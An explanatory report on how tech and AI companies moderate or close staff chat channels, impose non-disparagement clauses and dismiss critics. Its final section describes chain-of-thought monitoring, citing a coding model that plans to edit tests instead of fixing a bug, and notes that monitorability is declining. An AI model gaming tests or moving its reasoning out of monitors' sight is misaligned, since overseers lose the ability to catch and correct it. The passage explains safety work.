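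A ban on certain subjects might not cover this post, since Meta's 2022 list, as Robison reported it, doesn't include military contracts. Google's Memegen ban would be harder to apply to this channel. It lists "military conflicts" among the forbidden subjects and ends with "other international affairs unrelated to Google". A contract is plainly related to Google, so the post should stay. But the engineer may object to the contract because of a war the air force is fighting, and a moderator could decide that the war is unrelated to Google. The engineer could then say that the contract is wrong but not why. A similar dispute, involving both national policy and company business, arose in early 2026. Staff said that Google was removing Memegen posts critical of its contracts with the US immigration agency ICE and warning people who posted about it, according to Blood in the Machine's *Google is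 censoring anti-ICE speech in the workplace*.

Under a rule about manner, such as Google's 2019 ban on trolling and name-calling, the engineer's post is allowed because it is polite and insults nobody. If she then learns who signed the contract and writes that he misled the team, a moderator has to decide whether that is a personal attack or a fair accusation. Google's guidelines also discouraged controversies that make colleagues feel they don't belong, and a former soldier on the team might feel that way.

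With an opt-in space, a moderator would send the engineer to a forum for political issues, where she could argue as long as she liked. This would spare colleagues who want to get on with their work, but those colleagues also build the model, and they may never see her question. Whether her question belongs in that forum depends on whether the contract counts as "not related to work", and to someone working on the model it clearly is related.

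A rule about manner seems best for this post, provided it explicitly allows staff to criticise decisions and ask who made them. Opt-in spaces suit general politics better, and they could also host arguments that have gone on for days. The engineer could post her objection once in the product channel with a link to a longer discussion elsewhere, so her colleagues could see it without having to follow every reply.

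### Colleagues, focus and criticism of management

Gibson's case for moderation is mainly about scale. In a small company, he said, someone can quickly correct a colleague who says something hurtful. At Google, which had about 150,000 people by then, as many as 50,000 might see the remark before anyone corrected it. Some of the people asking for protection had unpopular opinions themselves. Kevin Cernekee, a Republican engineer whom Google dismissed in 2018, said there was "a lot of bullying" on its message boards, especially over political views.

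But Gibson did not want to shut down political discussion. When executives asked why Google hosted these conversations at all, he answered that staff can't build a camera that works well on darker skin without talking about the experience of people of colour, or tackle misinformation without talking about politics. He also thought it impossible to confine such conversations to the teams directly responsible. The same reasoning applies to AI companies, whose researchers can hardly discuss the misuse of a model without discussing governments and wars.

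Critics reply that moderators enforce vague rules mainly against people who challenge management. Managers write the rules and employ the moderators, and a post praising a new contract is unlikely to start a disruptive argument.

The best-documented example comes from October 2019, two months after Google's new guidelines. Google had hired Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security. Google's policy chief, Karan Bhatia, told employees that Taylor had not been involved in separating migrant children from their parents. BuzzFeed News then published emails showing that Taylor had shaped talking points on the detention of migrant children. Employees posted memes accusing Bhatia of misleading them, and moderators deleted at least two, according to *Some employees chafe as Google's new internal rules take hold* (Gallagher, 2019). Google had also removed a question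 about the appointment from Dory before a company-wide meeting.

One engineer called the removals censorship. The moderator who deleted the memes said the rules did not allow "memes that exist to humiliate" a colleague. Google confirmed the removals and said it still welcomed debate, but not attacks or name-calling. Whether the memes should have been removed is hard to judge, because an accusation that an executive misled staff is personal even when it is true. Removing the question is harder to defend, unless its wording was abusive, because a question gives the executive a chance to answer.

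But some critical posts stayed up, including a meme that mocked the removals and the post claiming that Google wanted to kill Memegen. The New York Times reported in 2024 that staff could still make fun of the company and its policies if they didn't attack individuals. 404 Media (2026) reported that, as Google opened its annual developer conference in May 2026, an employee mocked the company's AI products in a meme saying that the event "announces entirely new ways to slop". Google seems to tolerate jokes about its products better than accusations against named executives or posts about politically sensitive contracts.

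These cases don't establish that moderators treat critics of management more harshly overall. Reporters hear about removals mostly from people who objected to them, so they rarely learn of the ordinary insults that moderators delete without complaint. Gibson said employees saw the process as increasingly fair, but he was judging his own team and gave no figures. He also said Google gives its staff transparency reports on the posts that colleagues flag and what moderators do about them. If those reports counted criticism of executives separately, staff could check whether moderators remove it more often than other flagged posts.

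## Why companies close or restrict staff channels, and how staff read it

When a company closes a channel, it ends the discussion for everyone in it, including people who broke no rule, whereas removing a single post leaves the rest of the discussion in place. Staff often conclude that management wanted to stop the criticism, while managers cite leaks, harassment or lost working time. Either side can be right, and outsiders have only a few well-described cases to judge from.

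### Closures at AI companies

The best-documented case is xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok. On September 12, 2025, xAI began laying off at least 500 data annotators, who train Grok by rating its responses and labelling content. In Business Insider's *Inside xAI's tumultuous month*, several workers said the company shut off access to many of its public Slack channels shortly afterwards. They mentioned no stated reason or replacement, and xAI did not respond to a request for comment.

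Most of the annotators worked remotely, so they relied on Slack to find out what was happening. Some learned from a failed login that they had lost their jobs. Others watched the workspace's member count fall from more than 1,500 to about 1,000 in a day. On the Monday, the team's new leader, Diego Pasini, told an all-hands meeting that xAI planned no further cuts. Only 500 people could attend, about half of the remaining team. A few hours later the company dismissed more than a hundred others.

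xAI did not publicly explain why it closed the channels, so any account of its reasons is guesswork. It may have wanted to stop angry staff from sharing information with each other, but there are also innocent explanations. xAI was about to sort its remaining annotators into specialist teams, which would have made many old channels useless. It may also have feared that people who expected to be laid off next would copy confidential material. The same fear about people it had already laid off is a weaker explanation, since Business Insider reported that they lost their accounts within 20 to 30 minutes.

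There is little public evidence from other AI companies. No press report appears to describe OpenAI or Anthropic closing a staff channel in 2026, although staff at both companies argued that year about whether to release their most advanced models. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported from London on a complaint at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, about legally binding limits on speaking in public. Meta's 2021 decision to make some groups on safety and elections private is the closest earlier parallel to xAI's, though Meta did give leaks as its reason.

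Closures may happen more often than they are reported, because reporters hear about one only if somebody who used the channel tells them. A company can also limit a discussion without closing anything, by moving the related work to a private channel and letting the public one go quiet.

### Closures and limits at other companies

The evidence is better for companies outside AI, because more people have talked about what happened. The New York Times created a Slack channel called #newsroom-feedback in June 2020, after staff revolted over an opinion piece in which Senator Tom Cotton called for sending troops against Black Lives Matter protesters. Newsroom, technology and management staff could join. Posts from the channel soon leaked onto Twitter.

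On January 27, 2021, two New York Times executives told all employees in a memo that they were archiving the channel. According to The Fine Print's *The Way The New York Times Won Its Slack Back*, the executives wrote that confusion about how to raise concerns had "made some reluctant to speak up" and let others be disrespectful. Staff got several read-only channels in its place, along with #ask-the-editors, a channel for questions to the department that oversees journalistic standards. A spokesperson said the company had first consulted nearly 100 colleagues. She added that every question got an answer and that staff could ask questions anonymously at monthly meetings.

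Union leaders called the read-only channels "one-way channels". Kathy Zhang, an analyst and union organiser, thought management had disliked having one place where up to two thousand people could criticise the Times's coverage. When an executive used a read-only channel to argue against a strike at Wirecutter, the paper's product-review site, staff couldn't write replies, so they covered his post in raised-fist emojis. But Zhang said people could respond in #ask-the-editors, and the editor in charge tried to answer as many questions as he could. Some senior reporters welcomed the changes and told The Fine Print that a small, vocal group had caused most of the discontent on Slack.

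Shopify, which makes software for online shops, required every Slack channel with more than 100 members to have a volunteer "channel champion", who set its rules and reported hate speech and other improper behaviour. Bienasz's *Shopify Reportedly Appoints 'Channel Champions' and Shuts Down Slack Channels* summarises what eight current and former employees told the news site Insider in 2022. A former employee said champions often didn't report off-topic conversations because they didn't want colleagues to see them as snitches.

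Managers at Shopify also closed heated threads and channels themselves, as they did in early 2022 when staff complained about their share packages while the share price was falling steeply. That March, after more than 300 comments about a news article, a vice president of engineering thanked people for their thoughts and closed the thread. Shopify said its policies were meant to keep Slack "a productive tool" for a large, scattered workforce. The employees described measures against "negative and off-topic" discussion of the company, which is a different aim because a negative comment can be on topic.

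The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the software company Basecamp restricted the subjects staff could discuss rather than the channels they could use. In June 2020 some Coinbase staff walked out after the chief executive, Brian Armstrong, declined to commit the company to a public statement supporting Black Lives Matter. That September he announced that Coinbase would not debate political causes unrelated to its mission, and offered four to six months' pay to anyone who preferred to leave. About 60 people, or 5% of staff, had accepted by early October.

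Basecamp lost a much larger share of its staff. Employees had been arguing about a list of customers' names that customer-service staff found funny and had kept for years. Some of the names were Asian or African. In April 2021 one of the founders, Jason Fried, banned "societal and political discussions" from the company's internal account and abolished staff committees, including a new one on diversity. The other founder, David Heinemeier Hansson, said colleagues could continue such conversations on outside apps such as Signal. The founders offered up to six months' pay to people who left, and within days about 20 of fewer than 60 employees said they were leaving.

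These numbers don't measure how much staff dislike a ban on politics, because some people would take six months' pay whatever the policy, and Basecamp made several unpopular changes at once. Many of its staff decided to leave after a bitter company meeting that Friday, and Fried later apologised for the turmoil. A year after his announcement, Armstrong wrote that Coinbase had more than doubled its headcount without becoming less diverse. But the people who objected most had probably left by then, so later calm at either company is poor evidence that staff came to agree with the policy.

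### The reasons companies give

Leaks are the reason for restricting staff channels that AI companies can most easily support with recent examples. In June 2026 Anthropic's models went offline after its dealings with the Trump administration broke down. Staff discussed the shutdown in internal chats, and some of those chats reached The New York Times. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traced the breakdown partly to personality clashes and reported that Anthropic had made things worse by enlisting a security expert whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". A White House official said the government had never wanted the shutdown and that its "hands were tied". If a company's fortunes depend partly on whether officials like the people they deal with, a leaked rude remark from staff chat can hurt it even if it reveals no technical secrets.

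Anthropic already knew this from Amodei's leaked Slack post about OpenAI. According to To Vima, he also wrote in it of "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". He apologised publicly in March in an interview with The Economist, which TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo criticizing Pentagon* (2026) summarises. Gregory C. Allen, a senior adviser quoted there, thought the government should tolerate the friction, because punishing Amodei over a leaked post would damage its relations with Silicon Valley.

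The risk of a leak rises with the number of readers. If each reader had a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of passing a given message to a reporter, the message would leak about 0.2% of the time in a channel of 20 people and about 18% of the time in a channel of 2,000. This is a good reason to use smaller channels for sensitive subjects, but a weaker reason to close a channel where staff discuss a decision that newspapers have already reported.

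Companies can also leave channels open and look for the leaker. OpenAI's security team feeds news stories into a version of ChatGPT that can search staff Slack messages and email for the likely source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. Staff keep their channels but have a new reason to be careful about what they write there.

Lawyers worry that staff messages will be used in lawsuits. In US civil cases each side can demand the other's relevant documents, so an engineer's speculation may end up in front of a jury. Even a channel's name can be awkward. Some of the messages in a copyright case that book authors brought against OpenAI came from a Slack channel called "excise-libgen", after a library of pirated books. But courts can still demand messages from an archived channel, and a company that deletes them once it expects a lawsuit risks a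 penalty. Fear of litigation therefore explains a standard deletion schedule, or advice not to speculate in writing, better than it explains the sudden closure of one channel.

Before a company lists on a US stock exchange, securities law limits what it may say publicly about its prospects outside the official prospectus, so a leaked internal message can cause legal trouble. In 2011, while the discount company Groupon was preparing to list, its chief executive, Andrew Mason, defended its finances in a memo to staff. The memo leaked, and Groupon had to address it in its filings. Anthropic faced the same restrictions before its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day, Nolan reports, and the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spoke to them. A company that restricts staff chat before listing may be following its lawyers'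 advice, trying to avoid embarrassment, or both.

Intruders are another concern, as Cathedral's access to Anthropic's Slack conversations showed. In July 2024 hackers published more than a terabyte of data from Disney's Slack, and within months Disney told staff that it would stop using Slack, a decision that affected everyone. A company that cites security when it closes only the channel where staff criticise its leaders needs to explain why the other channels are safer.

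Harassment is a stronger reason to close a channel than critics sometimes allow. Bari Weiss, a columnist who resigned from the Times in July 2020, wrote that colleagues "openly demeaned" her work and character on company-wide channels while senior editors took part. Heated discussions led Shopify to close a channel, and one of them began when staff found a noose emoji on Slack. Aggressive channels can also silence people. Fortune compares Amodei's blunt style with the "radical transparency" of the investor Ray Dalio, and notes critics' warning that a no-holds-barred culture could make employees more closed off. Disciplining the few who abuse their colleagues might therefore help some people to speak, and so might closing the channel, if they have somewhere else to do it.

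Armstrong's main argument at Coinbase was that internal strife is a distraction. He wrote that it had damaged productivity at companies such as Google and Facebook. If 2,000 people at a large company each spend two minutes reading an argument, it takes up about 67 hours of work. Distraction is a better reason to move general politics out of busy channels than to end arguments about the company's own products.

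Size makes all these problems worse and can itself be a reason to close or restrict a channel. In its memo, the Times complained that "sprawling, poorly defined channels" made complex issues hard to discuss, and an argument with 300 replies is hard to follow. But channels grow gradually, so size doesn't explain why a company closes one in a particular week, when it had almost as many members a month earlier.

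### Why a closure is ambiguous

Most of these reasons apply to any large staff channel most of the time, so a manager who wants to end criticism can nearly always find one that sounds honest. Channels closed for honest reasons also nearly always contain criticism, so staff can't tell from the closure alone whether the manager meant to end it.

Staff also see only part of what led to a channel's closure. If three people have complained privately to human resources about abuse in the channel, the company can't easily tell everyone else without exposing them. Lawyers may also forbid managers to mention an investigation. The hundreds of members who behaved well then lose their channel without being told why, and the criticism they remember seems the obvious cause.

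Managers may not be sure of their own motives either. An executive who has spent a month reading attacks on her decision may sincerely believe that the channel has become toxic. She may be right, but she might also have acted more slowly if the attacks had been on somebody else. A useful test is whether she would have closed the channel if the same number of people had been equally rude about something that didn't embarrass the company. It makes less sense to ask whether she was "really" responding to harassment or to criticism, because she may have been responding to both.

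Closing a channel for innocent reasons can still discourage staff from raising objections, so a company that wants to hear them has to consider how the closure will look as well as whether it is justified.

### Five tests

Staff can only infer why a company closed a channel. They can look at when the company closed it, whether it treated different views equally, how much notice it gave, what replaced the channel and what happened to the old messages.

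People notice the timing of a closure first and often give it too much weight. A closure the day after an embarrassing petition is suspicious if the channel was normally quiet. But if people criticise management there every day, any closure will come just after criticism, whatever the reason for it. The Times's #newsroom-feedback existed for complaints, so their coming before its closure is almost no evidence that they caused it.

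A neutral rule treats supporters and critics of a decision alike. Apple didn't apply its rules neutrally in 2021, when it refused to let staff create a Slack channel about equal pay. It said its rules didn't allow such channels, yet staff had channels for dogs and dad jokes. A neutrally worded rule can still be unfair, because silencing both sides favours whoever made the decision. At The New York Times, an executive could post against the Wirecutter strike in a read-only channel, while the strike's supporters could respond only with emojis.

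Advance notice gives staff time to object, save what they need and suggest an alternative, so a manager who wants to stop an argument quickly has less reason to give it. Staff can also check a stated reason against what the company does next. Without one, they have to guess what was wrong with the old channel and may avoid more than the company meant to forbid. Korbak, Wang and Balesni made a similar complaint about their own case in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. They said everyone at the company was "left guessing where the line is". Sometimes a company has to act at once, for example when someone posts a password or a threat, but it can still explain itself afterwards.

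When a company closes a staff channel, an equally open replacement is probably the best evidence of an innocent motive, because it is what a manager who wanted to suppress criticism would least want to provide. A replacement is equally open if the same people can join, post without approval and read one another's replies. A form that sends questions privately to management isn't equally open, even if managers answer every question, because staff can't see how many colleagues share their concern.

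Access to old messages after a channel closes shows whether the company wanted only to end a conversation or also to remove the record of it. Archiving keeps the record. Deletion is weak evidence of the company's motive if it follows a schedule that applies to every channel. But if the company deletes one contentious channel and keeps the rest, staff have good reason to be suspicious, particularly if somebody had posted a safety warning there.

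The table applies these tests to the five cases.

| Case | Timing | Neutral between views? | Notice and reasons | Equally open replacement? | Old messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, 2025 | Shortly after mass layoffs began | Affected many channels; no report that it singled out a view | None reported | None reported | Workers said they lost access |
| The New York Times, 2021 | Seven months after the channel opened | Closed to all, but managers could still post in read-only channels | Memo to all staff with reasons | Partly: staff could ask questions and reply in one channel | Archived |
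| Shopify, 2020 to 2022 | During heated arguments | Doubtful: employees said it discouraged "negative" discussion | A brief message in one case | None reported | Not reported |
| Coinbase, 2020 | About three months after a walkout | Covered all politics unrelated to the company's mission | Public post with reasons and an exit offer | None at work | Not affected, as far as is known |
| Basecamp, 2021 | During a dispute about customers' names | Covered all social and political views | Public post with reasons, but little warning | Outside apps only | Not affected, as far as is known |

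xAI comes out worst, though partly because so little is known. A gap in the reporting isn't proof that the company gave no notice. The Times did much better than its union critics suggested on notice and on keeping old messages, and their complaint is strongest on the replacement. Shopify's closures look most like a response to criticism, especially the one that followed complaints about pay, but the evidence comes from anonymous employees, some of whom had recently lost their jobs.

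Coinbase's rule against political discussion was not entirely neutral. Armstrong said the company might still engage with a bill about cryptocurrency, so staff could still discuss politics that affected its business. An AI company that copied the rule would need a similar exception for AI safety laws and military contracts.

### A worked example

Staff can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief with new evidence, to combine these clues. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose an employee hears that her company has closed a channel. Before learning anything else, she thinks there is a 30% chance that the motive was suppressive, meaning that management mainly wanted to stop criticism, and a 70% chance that it was innocent.

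She then learns that the closure came the day after staff criticised a new contract. She judges this timing three times as likely if the motive was suppressive as if it was innocent. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by three:

(30 / 70) × 3 = 90 / 70

Odds of 90 to 70 are a probability of 90 / 160, or about 56%, so she now thinks suppression is slightly more likely than not.

She then learns that the company gave two weeks' notice and opened a new channel where everyone can post. She judges this three times as likely if the motive was innocent, so she divides the odds by three. This brings them back to 30 to 70, a belief of 30%.

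In a hypothetical set of 1,000 closures, 300 are suppressive and 700 are innocent. If 60% of the suppressive closures and 20% of the innocent ones come just after criticism, that gives 180 suppressive and 140 innocent closures, so 56% of the closures that follow criticism are suppressive. If the company also provides notice and an open replacement in 20% of those 180 cases and 60% of those 140, then 36 suppressive and 84 innocent closures remain, and 30% of these 120 are suppressive.

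People who start with different beliefs will disagree even if they weigh the evidence in the same way. An employee who has watched the company punish critics might start at 60%, and the timing alone would take him to 82%. A manager who trusts her colleagues might start at 10% and reach only 25%. Once they learn about the notice and the new channel, they return to 60% and 10%, and each may find the other unreasonable. Learning more about the closure might help them agree, and so might discussing the earlier events that made him more suspicious.

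The calculation assumes that a manager with a given motive is just as likely to provide notice and a replacement whether or not the closure comes just after criticism. That may be false, because a manager who wants to suppress criticism and knows that the timing looks bad has an extra reason to announce the closure politely and open a new channel that she expects few people to join. Notice and a replacement would then be weaker evidence of innocence, and if they were only one and a half times as likely under an innocent motive, the employee's belief would fall from 56% to 46% instead of 30%. The employee could learn more by waiting a few months to see whether colleagues use the new channel to criticise the company, and whether managers leave it open when they do.

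## Contracts that limit what staff may say

When a company closes a staff chat channel, employees may want to take the argument outside the company. What they can say there depends partly on their contracts. Staff at AI companies routinely accept a confidentiality duty, which bars them from revealing training methods, unreleased models, customers' data or anything else the company keeps secret. Some have also signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise the company even if they reveal nothing secret.

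Suppose a former engineer wants to publish this sentence: "I left because I think the company released its latest model too soon." The release is public and the rest is her opinion, so a confidentiality clause shouldn't stop her. A non-disparagement clause probably would, because the sentence makes the company look bad. If she adds "after it failed four of nine safety tests", and the test results are secret, she breaches both clauses.

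A non-disparagement clause can also cover true statements. A critic sued for defamation will usually win if she can show that what she wrote is true, but she has no such defence under a typical non-disparagement clause.

Even without a non-disparagement clause, the engineer's duty of confidentiality makes her criticism less persuasive. She may say the release came too soon, but she can't describe the failed tests, and readers can reasonably discount a warning without evidence.

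### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Once employees had worked long enough for their units to vest, they thought of them as their own. But the paperwork they had signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose the vested units. Someone who signs a release normally gives up only the right to sue over past grievances. OpenAI's release also forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

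Kelsey Piper revealed these terms on the news site Vox on May 17, 2024. Departing employees had to choose between staying silent and giving up what could be millions of dollars, according to AllSides' summary, *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). Business Insider quoted Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, who called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

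Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said the provision should never have been in any document and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published company documents that cast doubt on this. Altman had signed papers from April 2023 that gave OpenAI broad power over staff equity, and Jason Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their units. According to the Vox report that the blogger Hasnain quotes, Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that the team had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was "on me".

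Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew, because chief executives sign long legal documents without reading every clause. Kwon's signature is harder to explain this way, because the letter set out the condition in plain language.

On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the departure agreement. In a statement to CNBC, which NBC Los Angeles carried, the company said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered "a majority" of past employees, so some may still have been bound by clauses that outsiders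 couldn't see.

While the terms were secret, nobody could interpret a former employee's silence. The employee might have had no complaints, or might have been unable to mention either the complaints or the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post, said that OpenAI had silenced hundreds of former staff and argued that many current employees hadn't known. The post borrowed an idea from technology companies that publish a "warrant canary", a statement that they have never received a secret government demand for customers' data. If one arrives, the company deletes the statement, and customers can infer why. Former OpenAI staff could similarly declare that they were free to criticise the company, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

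OpenAI's current contracts are not public, so its own statements are the best guide to them. After the company's promises of May 2024, Altman wrote in August that it had voided non-disparagement terms for current and former employees. This doesn't rule out new clauses that people negotiate individually, for example in return for extra severance pay. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 criticised it publicly soon afterwards, which is consistent with the claim that departing staff no longer have to promise not to criticise the company. Departing staff must still keep the company's secrets.

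### The dispute at Google DeepMind

A similar argument began at Google DeepMind in London after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned on October 20, 2026. She had worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, and she objected to Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work in April, the day after Google announced a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, and used up sick leave and holiday until she resigned.

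Liguori had tried to object internally first. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the Israeli contract at a team meeting. She then posted links to news articles in internal channels. She said Google deleted the ones containing the word "genocide", citing a rule against "aggressive language".

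Her contract barred her for life from criticising Google, but she gave interviews, including one to the BBC. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different".

Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), The Washington Post reported the dispute on November 3 after reading one contract and interviewing two current employees, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. The ban on criticism in that contract continued after the employee left and had no end date. Google has not disclosed how many people have signed such a contract, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

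Dozens of employees joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal communication platform, one of the two told the Post. Some openly criticised the clause, while others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), a Polish account of the Post's report. Dozens is a small share of DeepMind's staff, but a clause against criticism may also deter people from criticising it under their own names. There is no report that Google closed the discussion.

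These employees want Google to delete the clause from contracts that staff have already signed. One of them told the Post that AI was "really consequential" and changing fast. Wilkins quotes the same person saying that staff warnings are often the only way the public finds out about harms.

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A spokesperson said Google had also removed the part that applied after employment ended from new recruits' contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." Google added that staff could raise concerns through internal channels.

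Google's answer deals with much of the complaint but leaves two gaps. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts remain unchanged, so longer-serving researchers still have the clause they signed. Google's concessions also cover only people who have left, so they do not protect current employees who criticise the company in public, whichever version of the contract they have.

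The DeepMind clause differs from OpenAI's old terms in important ways. Staff agreed to it when they could still have turned down the job. There is also no report that Google threatened anyone's vested shares or made the clause itself a secret. Still, many staff seem not to have known or remembered what they had signed until Liguori spoke about it.

### How an unenforced clause deters

OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity, and Google says it does not apply its clause to former staff. Even if both statements are true, the clauses could still have kept people quiet, because an employee has to decide whether to speak before she knows how the company will react.

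Uncertainty is part of what deters a former employee from speaking. An executive's promise to staff may not bind whoever runs the company in ten years. An English court might hold Google to the promise if she had relied on it, but she would need to ask a lawyer, and perhaps go to court, to find out. She also has to work out whether whistleblowing law would override the clause for what she wants to say. If Google deleted the clause, she wouldn't have to consider any of this.

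Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for someone who wins. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. In England the loser usually pays most, but rarely all, of the winner's costs, and the winner may have to cover them until then. A company worth trillions of dollars can afford a long case much more easily than an engineer can.

Unsold shares can matter even more. Suppose a former employee has $1 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 3% chance that the company will cancel it if she publishes her warning (both figures are invented). Her expected loss is 0.03 × $1,000,000, or $30,000, and she earns nothing by speaking. If her warning is right, most of the benefit goes to other people. Many people would also pay more than $30,000 to avoid a small risk of losing most of their savings.

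A private company can also put pressure on shareholders by controlling when they sell. OpenAI's staff could sell their units only at sales that the company organised, so those who left worried that it might exclude them even if it never cancelled their units. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former staff take part on equal terms. Google's shares are publicly traded, so former employees can sell vested shares without the company's permission, and a critic there mainly risks a lawsuit.

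The best evidence that unenforceable terms change behaviour comes from non-compete clauses, which forbid people to join a rival. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 US workers. Workers with non-competes were less likely to move to competitors, even in states whose courts don't enforce the clauses. Many gave the clause as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer, and their beliefs about the chance of a lawsuit mattered more than the actual law. Speaking out differs from changing jobs, but it also depends on what people think their employer might do.

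Liguori made a similar point in Ette Media's *Public still unaware of Google’s complicity* (2026), where she distinguished "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She and Kokotajlo both spoke despite the risk, but these terms probably deter people with moderate concerns more than people who are sure the company is doing grave harm. The public then hears mostly from the angriest critics, which makes it easier for a company to dismiss former staff as extreme.

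One of the DeepMind employees told the Post that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". That doesn't follow, because lawyers often copy old clauses into new contracts without much thought. But that explanation is weaker once staff have complained. If Google doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose very little by releasing everyone with a short written notice, as OpenAI did for most of its former staff in 2024.

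### What companies gain from these terms

A company can have fair reasons for wanting former staff to keep quiet. Spider's Web points out that a former employee can be wrong about the company. Readers may still trust her because she worked there, and the company may be unable to correct her without revealing secrets.

Non-disparagement clauses can also help end disputes. Suppose an engineer and her manager have fallen out, and each could damage the other's reputation. The company offers her six months' pay, both sides promise not to attack each other, and she can look for a new job without worrying about what her old employer will say about her. She might prefer this to a public argument.

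These reasons support a clause that an individual knowingly negotiates in return for something extra. They are much weaker reasons for a lifetime ban that every recruit has to accept, and they don't justify threatening to take back pay already earned. A company also doesn't need a ban on criticism to protect its technical secrets, since the confidentiality duty already does that.

A ban is easier to defend while someone still works for the company, because customers may mistake an engineer's post for an official statement and her colleagues have to go on working with her. But current staff also know the most about the newest models. An exception for serious safety concerns would let them raise such concerns, and the 2024 letter "A Right to Warn" asked companies for one.

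### Terms at Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Anthropic has also used non-disparagement clauses. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included them and said the company was removing them from its standard agreements. He told people who had signed one that they could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. That October the company added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. The commitment allowed non-disparagement clauses only if they didn't prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause. A former employee who wants to criticise Anthropic's treatment of its staff may therefore have less protection than one who criticises its safety testing.

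xAI's standard terms are not public. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking trade secrets before a planned move to OpenAI. The case relied partly on a confidentiality agreement, which reveals nothing about whether xAI also forbids criticism.

Meta doesn't publish its standard terms either, but it has enforced a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed a separation agreement containing one when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company, and Meta went to an arbitrator (a private judge), who ordered her to stop promoting it. Meta called the book false and defamatory. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, later said that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta replied that she had agreed to the terms voluntarily and had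 not yet had to pay anything. The order still allowed her publisher to sell the book, which became a bestseller.

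## Leak investigations, dismissals and claims of retaliation

An employer that suspects someone of breaking a confidentiality clause can sue, but dismissing them is quicker and doesn't require a judge. The company investigates, interprets its own rule and chooses the penalty, and it can keep the evidence private. If the dismissed employee had also been criticising the company, colleagues and outsiders have to guess whether the breach was the reason or a pretext.

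OpenAI's dismissal of Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in autumn 2026 is the most prominent recent case. All three have spoken publicly and OpenAI has replied, but much of the evidence is still secret.

### The argument over readable reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read it, or have another model read it, for signs of trouble. If a coding model writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the bug, a monitor can catch the plan before the model carries it out. This property, which researchers call monitorability, depends on the model doing its important thinking in words that people can follow.

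The three had worked on monitorability before they joined OpenAI. In their letter of October 8, Korbak and colleagues say they started a cross-industry position paper on the subject and that two of them were its lead authors. At OpenAI, Korbak studied why monitorability had dropped in Astra, the company's newest family of models. Balesni worked with other AI companies on commitments to preserve it. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the three as fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

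OpenAI's leaders did not publicly reject this goal. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, as calling monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Monitorability is hard to preserve partly for commercial reasons. A model can perform better by doing more of its thinking in internal calculations that never become text. A company that gives up this improvement alone may fall behind its rivals, which is why Balesni's work involved talking to people outside OpenAI.

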